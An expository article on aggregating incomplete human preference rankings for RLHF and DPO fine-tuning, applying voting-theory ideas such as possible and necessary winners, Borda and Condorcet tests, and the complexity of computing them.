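# Aggregating annotator feedback when each rater ranks only a few outputs

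## What do raters compare, and what do they leave unranked?

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one collective judgement. Developers of language models use it in fine-tuning, the stage of training that makes a model that already writes fluent text more useful and less harmful. They show people, called raters, several of the model's outputs (responses to prompts) and ask which is best. Each rater sees only a handful of outputs, and raters never make most of the possible comparisons. Voting theory, also known as social choice theory, has long dealt with a similar difficulty in elections where voters rank only some of the candidates. It offers ways to work out which conclusions follow from the rankings people gave and which depend on rankings they did not give.

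### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

The usual procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then sample several outputs for each prompt, collect raters' comparisons, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. The standard assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. In the last stage the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm maximizes the average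 of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the language model now gives to that output, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting point. Without it the model could drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

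Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective has a known best solution, and solved that solution backwards for the score. Apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone, the score of an output equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, and a Bradley–Terry comparison depends only on such differences. The comparisons can therefore train the language model directly, with the loss

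$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

where σ is the logistic function, s_w is the score, in this sense, of the output the rater preferred, and s_l is the score of the other one. Each training step pushes towards a higher probability for the preferred output and a lower one for the other, and it pushes harder when the model's current implicit scores have the pair in the wrong order.

With either method, the loss is an average over the comparisons raters made, so a pair that nobody compared adds no term to it. The trained model still gives both outputs a score or a probability, which comes from other comparisons and from how the network generalizes.

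### The InstructGPT format

Much of the later practice follows InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36, minus any ties. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts.

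The pairs that come out of one ranking are not independent, because a rater who puts output A above B and B above C has also put A above C. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. Keeping all pairs from a prompt together as one training item fixed the problem.

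The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). Ouyang and colleagues call this agreement quite high for so complex a task, and it is close to the 73% that researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries. Raters still disagreed on roughly one pair in four. At the lower rate, a second rater would differ from the first on about ten of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine outputs. Because of cost, a single contractor labelled most comparisons, so a typical prompt came with only one person's ranking of all the sampled outputs.

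Raters still usually compare outputs in pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the simplicity of pairs and their fit with probabilistic models of choice. Some datasets also contain ratings, written critiques or rankings of more than two outputs.

### A small example

Suppose a model writes four outputs, A, B, C and D, for one prompt, and three raters each rank three of them. The sign ≻ means "is better than".

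- Rater 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Rater 2: A ≻ C ≻ D
- Rater 3: B ≻ A ≻ D

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Raters who did not compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A–C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A–D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B–C | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| B–D | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| C–D | 1 | 0 | 1 and 3 |

Three raters and six pairs allow 18 comparisons, and these raters made nine. The other nine are missing because each rater saw all but one of the outputs. The most important missing comparison is probably rater 2's between A and B, since those two are tied and only rater 2 could break the tie.

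A pair that no rater compared is a worse problem. The example has no such pair, but without rater 2, C and D would be one. Raters 1 and 3 both ranked A and B above the third output they saw, which was C for one and D for the other, so their rankings don't show, even indirectly, which of C and D should rank higher.

Real datasets have an enormous number of unranked pairs, because raters do not normally compare answers to different prompts. Leaving these pairs unranked does not harm the final model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the language model that best satisfies the penalized objective. A missing comparison can do harm only when both outputs answer the same prompt.

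Some people's preferences are missing because nobody asked them to rank anything. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and the prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say that this group does not represent everyone the models will affect. Completing the raters' partial rankings does not solve this problem, because the people left out have no rankings to complete. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest using methods from research on citizens' assemblies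 to choose a small group that fairly represents a large population.

### Blanks, ties and refusals to choose

A blank in the table above means that a rater did not compare two outputs, not that the rater found them equally good or impossible to compare. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues use separate notation for preferring one of two options, considering them tied, considering them incomparable, and not yet having answered. Their example of incomparability is a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one. A buyer who knows everything relevant about both may still not wish to rank them, so asking more questions may well not produce a ranking, though it would fill in a blank.

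The same person can leave some items unranked because they are hard to compare and others because they are unfamiliar. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, imagine a poll about phone apps. The respondent prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping up with friends, but cannot rank the New York Times app against Gmail because they serve unrelated purposes. The poll also includes apps that the respondent has never opened and so cannot rank.

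Training data rarely keep these differences. OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT encouraged raters to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, but the team dropped the ties before training the reward model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also filtered out every tie, leaving a dataset of 6,858 comparisons between AI-built websites. Other developers prevent ties. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a preference scale with an even number of points has no middle, so the rater must lean one way. Dropping a tie loses information, because a tie is evidence that two scores should be close together, and without it training can push them apart.

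Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that practical methods discard incomparable pairs, whether an ambiguous request confused the rater or the rater saw a conflict between two aims, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. They argue that in the second case the refusal to choose is informative, because it shows where the aims conflict.

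The same ambiguity arises in voting. When a ballot leaves some candidates off, *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) allows two readings: the voter holds the missing candidates tied at the bottom, or has not compared them. The choice of reading can decide the result. If rater 2's blank is read as ranking B last, A beats B by two votes to one, and the deciding vote comes from someone who never read B. Ranking missing candidates last may be sensible when a voter knew all the candidates and listed only the good ones, but there is little reason to do the same with an output the software never showed the rater.

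### The vocabulary of voting

In voting theory, a *partial ranking* is a rater's order over only some of the outputs. A *completion* is a set of full rankings, one for each rater, that agrees with every comparison the raters made. In the example, rater 1's missing output D could go in any of four places (above A, between A and B, between B and C, or below C). The other two raters' rankings can also each be completed in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 completions. Completions are most suitable when raters would have a full ranking if asked for one. Terzopoulou and Endriss point out that when a person's preferences are themselves incomplete, a completion invents an opinion the person does not hold.

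A *voting rule* takes the raters' rankings and returns one or more winners. A *Condorcet winner* is an output that a majority prefers to each other output, compared one at a time. There need not be one. Suppose three raters rank three outputs as follows:

- X ≻ Y ≻ Z
- Y ≻ Z ≻ X
- Z ≻ X ≻ Y

Two of the three raters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a *majority cycle*. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each rater's are consistent, and whichever output is chosen, two of the three raters prefer another.

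Voting rules differ in how they handle majority cycles and in how much of each ranking they use. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them X ≻ Y ≻ Z, four X ≻ Z ≻ Y, nine Y ≻ Z ≻ X, four Z ≻ X ≻ Y and two Z ≻ Y ≻ X, which produces a majority cycle. The table applies six voting rules to these ballots, using the definitions in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014).

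| Rule | How it finds a winner | Winner here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Y (9 of 23) |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Z (4 of 23) |
| Borda | One point for each output ranked below, summed over raters | Z (25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X) |
| Copeland | One point for each other output that it beats by majority | Three-way tie |
| Maximin | Most votes in its own worst pairwise contest | Y (11, against 10 for Z and 8 for X) |
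| Single transferable vote | Drop the output with fewest first places, pass those votes to the next choice, and repeat | X (12 to 11 over Y, once Z is out) |

Plurality, veto and Borda are *positional scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking. Every option wins under at least one rule in the table, even though all 23 voters ranked them all. The winner therefore depends on the rule, and incomplete rankings add a second source of uncertainty.

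### Where fine-tuning differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out two differences between fine-tuning and an election. The possible outputs are endless, unlike a fixed list of candidates, and raters see only a small sample of them, with no guarantee about who judges which ones. Fine-tuning must also produce a function that can score any output, including those nobody has seen, while an election only has to pick a winner.

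In practice, the reward model mostly scores outputs that no rater has ranked. OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT for 256,000 episodes, and in each the reward model scored an output that the language model had just written. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict new raters' choices. They split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same screened pool, so the test is only weak evidence about people outside it.

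Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of extending preferences to new outputs from the problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that research on RLHF has worked almost entirely on the first, which would be reasonable if raters did not meaningfully disagree. When they do, the two problems interact. A voting rule that mishandles the tie between A and B picks the wrong output for one prompt, but a reward model that does so may repeat the mistake on every later output that resembles A or B.

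## Which outputs could still win, and which must win?

The three partial rankings in the example have 64 completions. A voting rule can return different winners for different completions, but some conclusions hold in all 64. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) introduced the terms *possible winner* for a candidate that wins in at least one completion and *necessary winner* for one that wins in every completion. There is always a possible winner, because every completion has a winner, but there may be no necessary winner. Each further comparison rules out some completions, so the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow. Once every ranking is complete, the two sets are the same.

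Because outputs can tie, Xia and Conitzer give each term two versions. A *co-winner* wins alone or ties for first place, while a *sole winner* wins alone. An output is a necessary co-winner if no rival finishes ahead of it in any completion, and a necessary sole winner if it finishes ahead of every rival in every completion. Two outputs can both be necessary co-winners if they tie for first place in every completion. A necessary co-winner is usually good enough for choosing the best of four outputs. From here on, "possible winner" and "necessary winner" mean the co-winner versions unless stated otherwise.

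### Ranges of Borda totals

With four outputs, the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first place to last. Rater 1 ranked A ≻ B ≻ C, so A gets 3 points, or 2 if D belongs above it. Rater 2 also put A first, so A gets 3 points, or 2 if B belongs above it. Rater 3 put A below B and above D, so A gets 2 points, or 1 if C belongs above it. A's total is therefore between 5 and 8. The same reasoning gives the ranges for B, C and D.

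| Output | Points from rater 1 | Points from rater 2 | Points from rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 5–8 |
| B | 1–2 | 0–3 | 2–3 | 3–8 |
| C | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0–3 | 1–6 |
| D | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–5 |

Neither C nor D can win, but a test proposed by Konczak and Lang wrongly counts them as possible winners. The test uses only the totals in the last column. An output is a possible winner if its highest total is at least as large as every rival's lowest total, and a necessary winner if its lowest total is at least as large as every rival's highest. All four outputs qualify as possible winners, since C can reach 6, D can reach 5, and A can fall to 5.

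A's minimum of 5 and C's maximum of 6 can't be compared directly because they come from different completions. A falls to 5 only if rater 1 puts D on top and rater 2 puts B on top. Both raters ranked A above C, so any output placed above A in their rankings is also above C, and C then gets at most 4 points overall. In the completions where C reaches 6, A has 7.

Xia and Conitzer reported the mistake in a footnote. Konczak and Lang had come close to noticing it, because they warned in a footnote of their own that this kind of test can fail for the maximin rule, where there may be no completion that gives one candidate its lowest score and another its highest. The test can fail for Borda for the same reason, and this affects their worked example. In one case of that example, one voter puts P first and S last without ordering Q and R, and two voters rank R ≻ Q ≻ P and leave out S. Q's highest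 total is 6 and no rival's lowest total is above 5, so Q passes the test. But each of the two voters gives R at least one point more than Q, and the remaining voter can give Q at most one point more than R, so R always finishes ahead of Q.

An output cannot win if its highest possible total is below some rival's lowest possible total. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, use this fact to discard candidates while they are still questioning voters. The test doesn't show that the remaining candidates can win, however, and in the example here it discards nothing.

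### Testing one rival at a time

Xia and Conitzer's correct algorithm for necessary winners works for every positional scoring rule. It compares the output under test, c, with one rival, w, at a time. For each rater it finds the completion of that rater's ranking in which w gains the most points on c (or loses the fewest), and then it adds these gains:

$$G(w,c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{T_i}\left[s_{T_i}(w)-s_{T_i}(c)\right]$$

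Here T_i ranges over the completions of rater i's ranking, and s_{T_i}(w) is the number of points w gets in T_i. G(w, c) is the largest lead w could have over c. Output c is a necessary co-winner exactly when G(w, c) is zero or less for every rival w, and a necessary sole winner exactly when it is below zero for every rival w.

The algorithm does not need to list the completions. If the rater did not rank c above w, it places only the outputs the rater ranked above w ahead of w, and only the outputs the rater ranked below c behind c, which is always possible in the same completion.

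If the rater ranked c above w, no completion can reverse them, so the algorithm places w as close behind c as possible. It leaves between them only the outputs that the rater placed there, and treats everything from c to w as a block. Unranked outputs can go above or below the block, so the block can often take several positions, and the algorithm tries each one. Under plurality the position matters, because moving the block off the top takes away c's only point from this rater. Under Borda the gap in points between c and w is the same wherever the block sits.

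The algorithm can treat each ranking separately because a total is a sum over raters, and how one rater's ranking is completed doesn't restrict how another's is completed. Combining the completions that are worst for c against w, one from each rater, gives a single completion of the whole set in which w's lead over c equals G(w, c). The algorithm can also treat each rival separately, since any rival finishing ahead of c stops c from winning, even if that rival doesn't come first. Konczak and Lang's test goes wrong because it completes the same rater's ranking one way for c and another way for w.

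The table applies the algorithm to A.

| Rival | Gain on A from rater 1 | Gain on A from rater 2 | Gain on A from rater 3 | Largest lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| C | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| D | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

In the first row, rater 1 ranked A above B, so B does best directly below A. Rater 2 never saw B, so B can go on top, one place above A. Rater 3 ranked B above A, and C can go between them to widen the gap to two places. In that completion B has 8 points and A has 6, so A is not a necessary winner. B is not a necessary winner either, because the same calculation with A and B swapped shows that A could lead B by 4 points.

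C and D are not possible winners, because C always trails A by at least one point and D trails by even more. A and B are both possible winners, because each can reach 8 points and no output can reach more. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) uses the same shortcut, along with the related fact that only outputs with the highest attainable total can be necessary winners.

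The raters' rankings rule out C and D as winners but don't determine which output wins. Although C cannot win, it finishes two points ahead of B in some completions. A developer who wants training labels that hold in every completion could use "A is better than C" and "A is better than D", but not "B is better than C".

The shortcut for possible winners does not always give an answer. A possible winner needs a single completion of the rankings in which no rival beats it, and lowering one rival in a ranking may raise another. For Borda and most other scoring rules, deciding whether a candidate is a possible winner is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Necessary winners are much easier to find. Chakraborty and colleagues found them in under two seconds for 200 candidates and 10,000 simulated voters, each of whom had ranked only some of the candidates.

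### Condorcet winners

Konczak and Lang defined possible and necessary Condorcet winners in the same way, and here their test is correct. An output is a necessary Condorcet winner if, for each rival, more than half of all raters have ranked it above that rival. It is a possible Condorcet winner if, for each rival, fewer than half have ranked the rival above it. Missing comparisons count against an output when testing for a necessary winner and in its favour when testing for a possible one. The test is simple because placing an output as high as possible in every ranking helps it against all its rivals at once, without trade-offs between them.

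Walsh (2009), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, turned this into a check with three possible results: a candidate is certain to be the Condorcet winner, no candidate can be, or more answers are needed to decide. The example needs more answers. Two of the three raters already rank A above C, two rank A above D, and A is tied with B so far. C and D therefore can't be Condorcet winners, which leaves A and B, the same two outputs as under Borda.

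### Asking rater 2 about A and B

Nine comparisons are missing, but one answer from rater 2 is enough to produce a necessary winner.

Suppose rater 2 prefers A to B. The most B can gain on A in that ranking falls from +1 to −1, and B's largest possible lead over A falls from +2 to 0. C and D still cannot catch A, so A is a necessary co-winner. A is not yet a necessary sole winner, because in some completions A and B finish with 7 points each. If rater 3 also prefers A to C, B can no longer tie with A.

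Suppose instead that rater 2 prefers B to A. Rater 2 had already ranked A ≻ C ≻ D, so this one answer settles three comparisons and completes the ranking as B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D. A's largest possible lead over B falls from 4 points to 0, and C and D finish at least 2 points behind B, so B is a necessary co-winner.

The same question leaves no tie under the Condorcet criterion. Whichever output rater 2 prefers is preferred to each other output by two of the three raters, which makes it a necessary Condorcet winner. Copeland, maximin and any other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner would return it alone. A developer using one of these rules could stop after this answer, while one using Borda would have to decide whether a possible tie matters.

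### When to stop asking

Walsh gives the usual reasons for asking no more questions than necessary: they take time and effort, and people may not want to reveal all their preferences. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) traces the problem of when to stop asking to Conitzer and Sandholm in 2002, before the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" existed. With those terms, we can say exactly when to stop.

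If some output is a necessary winner, no further answer can change the result, so the developer needs no more questions to find a winner. If there is no necessary winner, every output loses in some completion that fits the raters' answers so far. Any output the developer declares the winner could then be the wrong one, and no analysis of the same answers can remove that risk. A developer who stops as soon as there is a necessary winner therefore stops neither too early nor too late, provided the raters' answers are correct and they would not change them.

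If a rule can return ties, finding one necessary winner may not be enough to end the questioning. Lang says this depends on the context. Konczak and Lang end the questioning only when the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same outputs, so that the full list of winners is known. If rater 2 has chosen A, A is a necessary winner but B is still a possible one, so by this standard the questions should continue. Rules with a built-in tie-break avoid this problem.

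The test is easiest to understand under plurality, when raters answer one at a time and each names a single favourite. Lang points out that the leading output cannot be overtaken once its lead at least equals the number of raters still to answer.

How soon a winner becomes certain depends on the rankings, but Shah and Yu note that under almost all prominent rules it cannot happen until at least half of the voters have answered something. Before then, the voters who haven't answered are a majority and could all favour another candidate. In datasets like InstructGPT's, usually one person ranked the outputs for a prompt. That person's favourite is a necessary winner if nobody else's opinion counts. If the decision is meant to reflect a larger group, the other members are raters with empty rankings, and no output is a necessary winner.

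*Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain* (2016) cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that, for many common rules, finding the winner can take on the order of mn log m questions in the worst case, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters. That is about as many as learning every voter's full ranking by sorting. Real preferences usually require fewer questions. Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, found that well-chosen questions worked well on several real datasets. Shah and Yu tested a procedure that asks voters for their favourite, then their next favourite, and so on. On at least 7,000 sets of real rankings for each rule, it typically needed about twice as many answers as someone who knew the rankings in advance would need.

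### Why sparse rankings rarely give a necessary winner

Those voters could choose from the full list of candidates, so any candidate they had not yet named must rank below the ones they had. A rater who ranks three outputs never saw the others, so those could fall anywhere in the rater's full ranking. Lang warns that with rankings of this kind, almost all candidates are typically possible winners.

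The example is already close to that situation. C cannot win because it trails A by at least one point. If rater 1 had not seen B and had said only A ≻ C, C could tie with A for first place at 7 points each.

For Borda, a short calculation shows how much of the field each rater must see before there can be a necessary winner. Suppose each rater ranks t of the m outputs, and take the most favourable case for some output c, in which every rater sees it and puts it first. In one such ranking:

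- Each of the m − t unseen outputs could belong on top, with all the other unseen outputs also above c. That would put it m − t points ahead of c. Over all the unseen outputs, these leads add up to (m − t)².
- The outputs that the rater did see trail c by at least 1, 2, …, t − 1 points, which adds up to t(t − 1)/2.

If the leads outweigh the deficits, then at least one rival has a positive G(w, c) once the gains from all the raters are added, and c is not a necessary winner. A necessary winner can therefore exist only if

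$$(m-t)^2 \le \frac{t(t-1)}{2}$$

If each rater ranks four outputs, a necessary winner is possible only when there are at most six outputs in total. The limit is four when each rater ranks three outputs, as in the example, and three when each rater compares a single pair. A necessary Condorcet winner has a similar limit. More than half of the raters must have ranked it above each of its m − 1 rivals, and each rater can supply at most t − 1 of those comparisons, so m must be less than 2t − 1. If each rater compares a single pair, a necessary Condorcet winner is therefore possible only when there are two outputs.

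Neither limit depends on the number of raters. Suppose a thousand people each compare one pair out of four outputs, and everyone who sees A prefers it. A is still not a necessary winner under Borda, though most people would call that strong evidence for A, because the definition counts even the unlikely completion in which the raters all place A below the outputs they never saw.

Fuller data can also leave the winner undecided. Chakraborty and colleagues computed possible winners for two real datasets, one with 5,456 people's ratings of up to 24 categories of travel attraction and one with 228 people's comparisons of eight desserts. Both datasets had several possible winners under each of the three scoring rules the researchers tried.

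## How hard is it to compute possible and necessary winners?

Chakraborty and colleagues found all the possible winners in each real dataset in under 23 seconds. No known method is guaranteed to be that fast on every dataset, because in the worst case the time needed grows very quickly with the number of outputs. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast this worst-case time grows.

A problem is in the class *P*, and counts as easy, if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size of the data, such as its square or cube. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is C a possible winner?" is in NP because a completion in which C wins proves the "yes". Checking that completion is quick, but finding it may require searching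 an enormous number of others. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

A problem is in the class *coNP* if every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is A a necessary winner?" is in coNP because a single completion in which A loses proves that the answer is "no". The *coNP-complete* problems are the hardest in coNP, and they also have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

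### Results for common voting rules

Xia and Conitzer settled both questions for most well-known rules. Three of the rules in the table need definitions. Under *k-approval*, each rater gives one point to each of their top k outputs. Under *Bucklin*, we find the smallest k for which some output is in the top k of more than half of the raters, and that output wins. *Ranked pairs* goes through the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle, and returns the output at the top of the resulting order.

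| Rule | Is this output a possible winner? | Is it a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P |
| Veto | P | P |
| Borda, k-approval (k ≥ 2) | NP-complete | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | P |
| Copeland | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Single transferable vote | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The last column matters most to a developer who wants to know when to stop asking questions. Borda, maximin and Bucklin have a fast test for this, but under Copeland, ranked pairs or single transferable vote, the developer may already have enough answers and have no quick way to find out.

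Checking whether output A is a necessary winner is harder under Copeland than under Borda because Copeland scores come from many separate pairwise contests. To show that A might lose, one has to choose which contests to swing against A and towards a rival, and one way of completing a rater's ranking may help in one contest and hurt in another. Under Borda, one can add up the worst case for A from each rater.

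The difficulty of computing possible winners under plurality with runoff depends on how ties count. This rule holds a final between the two outputs with the most first places. Xia and Conitzer show that testing for a possible co-winner is in P, while testing for a possible sole winner is NP-complete.

### Which scoring rules are easy

The first published answer for scoring rules was partly wrong. In the abstract of their 2005 paper, Konczak and Lang wrote that possible and necessary winners can both be computed in polynomial time for every positional scoring rule, relying on their faulty test of highest and lowest totals. The claim holds for necessary winners, but Xia and Conitzer showed that finding possible winners is NP-complete for a class of scoring rules that includes Borda.

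Two further papers settled the complexity of the possible-winner problem for *pure* scoring rules. A rule is pure if inserting one more value into its list of points for m outputs gives its list for m + 1 outputs, and all the familiar rules qualify. Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, proved that the problem is in P for plurality and veto and NP-complete for every other pure rule except one, which they left open. That rule gives two points for first place, none for last place and one for everything in between. Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for that rule too. The problem is NP-complete even for 2-approval, which depends only on which two outputs each rater likes best.

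Plurality is easy because each ranking gives its only point to one output. In the example, a full ranking by rater 1 could have A or D on top, since rater 1 never saw D. Rater 2's top output could be A or B, and rater 3's could be B or C. To test whether C can win, we put it on top wherever possible, which is only in rater 3's ranking, so it gets one point. C then ties for first if raters 1 and 2 put different outputs on top. Rater 1 can choose A and rater 2 can choose B, so C is a possible winner, in a three-way tie. A similar test shows that D is also a possible winner. All four outputs are therefore possible winners under plurality, but only A and B are under Borda.

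With more raters, Betzler and Dorn treat this as a network-flow problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly and exactly. Each remaining rater sends one unit to an output that could top that rater's ranking. For c to be a co-winner, no rival can receive more units than c has points. If all the units can be sent within this limit, c is a possible winner. Veto works the same way with last places, except that each rival must receive enough of them to bring it down to c's level.

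### Why a few open pairs are enough

Finding possible winners can be NP-complete even when each rater's ranking leaves only a few pairs of outputs undetermined. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, looked for the smallest number of undetermined pairs per ranking at which the problem becomes NP-complete. This number is two for Borda, maximin and Bucklin, and four for k-approval. For Copeland it is two if a tied contest earns either nothing or a full point, and one if it earns something in between, such as the usual half point. With fewer undetermined pairs, the problem is in P or, where the threshold is one, the rankings are already complete.

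Even a few open pairs per ranking can allow a huge number of completions. If a thousand raters each leave one pair open, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ completions. But the search is hard because the choices of how to order these pairs interact, as Borda shows.

If a Borda ranking has one open pair, the two outputs must be neighbours, and ordering them gives one extra point to one or the other. This is again a flow problem. If it has two open pairs, one output may be free to go above, between or below two neighbours whose order is known. If it moves from above both to below both, it loses two points and each neighbour gains one, so one decision changes three totals. A flow algorithm can send a point to either of two outputs, but it cannot require that either both neighbours get a point or neither does.

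A rater who has seen every output but one leaves m − 1 pairs unordered. With five or more outputs, m − 1 is at least as large as any of the numbers above.

### When raters rank only the outputs they saw

Those results allow any pattern of missing comparisons, so the hard cases could have involved patterns that raters never produce. Raters who rank only the outputs they have seen give a complete order on those outputs and no comparisons involving the rest. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020) call this a *partial chain* in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*.

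Chakraborty and Kolaitis prove that finding possible winners is still NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality and veto, even when every vote is a partial chain. Their proof for 2-approval starts from a matching problem already known to be NP-complete. Given q workers, q shifts, q machines and a list of acceptable worker–shift–machine triples, the problem is to decide whether one can choose q triples from the list so that every worker, shift and machine appears exactly once.

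To turn this into a question about possible winners, we create one output for each worker, shift and machine, plus a target output c, a helper output d and a filler that cannot win. For each triple on the list, we add a rater who has seen everything except d and that triple's machine, and who ranks the triple's worker first and its shift second. We then add raters with complete rankings to adjust the totals. The table gives the totals if d and the machines stay out of the top two in all the incomplete rankings.

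| Output | Points relative to c | What must happen for c to win or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker | 1 ahead | Loses at least 1 |
| Each shift | 1 ahead | Loses at least 1 |
| Each machine | 1 behind | Gains at most 1 |
| d | q behind | Gains at most q |

The incomplete rankings all have c below the worker and the shift, so c gets no points from them and its total is fixed. The rest follows from the limits in the table:

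- A worker in first place drops out of the top two only if both unseen outputs, d and the machine, go above it.
- Each of the q workers has to drop out at least once, and d can gain only q points, so this happens in exactly q rankings, one for each worker.
- Each machine can gain only one point, so these q rankings involve q different machines.
- Now d and the machines have no room for any more points. The shifts must therefore lose their points in the same q rankings, which means that these involve q different shifts.

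The q rankings correspond to q triples that use every worker, shift and machine once. Conversely, any such set of triples gives a completion in which c ties for first place. A fast algorithm for possible winners would therefore also solve the matching problem quickly.

Each incomplete ranking in this proof omits only two outputs, and the chains that Chakraborty and Kolaitis construct for the other rules omit at most two. Hard cases can therefore arise even when raters have ranked almost all the outputs.

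### Groups, favourites and late arrivals

Other kinds of incomplete ranking are sometimes easier. In a *partitioned* ranking, the rater sorts all the outputs into ordered groups but does not compare outputs within a group, as with star ratings. A *truncated* ranking is a special case in which the rater ranks some favourites, and perhaps some least favourites, and leaves the rest as one group. Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, proved that for partitioned rankings the possible winner problem is in P for every rule with only two different point values, which includes k-approval. It is also in P for the rule that gives two points for first place, none for last, and one for every place in between. It remains NP-complete for rules with four or more different values, such as Borda, and for most rules with three.

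| Rule | Any incomplete rankings | Partitioned rankings | Partial chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | P | P | P |
| 2-approval | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Groups help because they limit how far an output can move. Under 2-approval, at most one group in each ranking spans both second and third place. Every output above that group gets a point, every output below it gets none, and the remaining points can go to any members of the group. Assigning those points is another flow problem. In a partial chain, by contrast, unseen outputs can land anywhere, and can push the rater's first-ranked output out of the top two.

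Kenig also shows that with partitioned rankings it is always safe to place the output under test as high as its group allows. This shortcut can fail with partial chains. In Kenig's example, raters rank four outputs, here called E, F, G and H, and the rule gives 3, 1, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place. Two raters rank them E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ H and two rank them F ≻ E ≻ G ≻ H, which gives E and F 8 points each. A fifth rater has compared only E and F, and prefers F. If E goes as high as it can in this last ranking, it comes second to F, and F wins by 11 points to 9. E can win only if it goes third instead. With G first and F second, E and F then get one point each and tie for first with 9.

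This cannot happen under Borda, where each place is worth one point more than the place below it. Moving E up past some unseen outputs gains it a point for each, and no output that stays above E can gain more than that. The hard part under Borda is arranging the outputs below E, because no two of them can take the same place.

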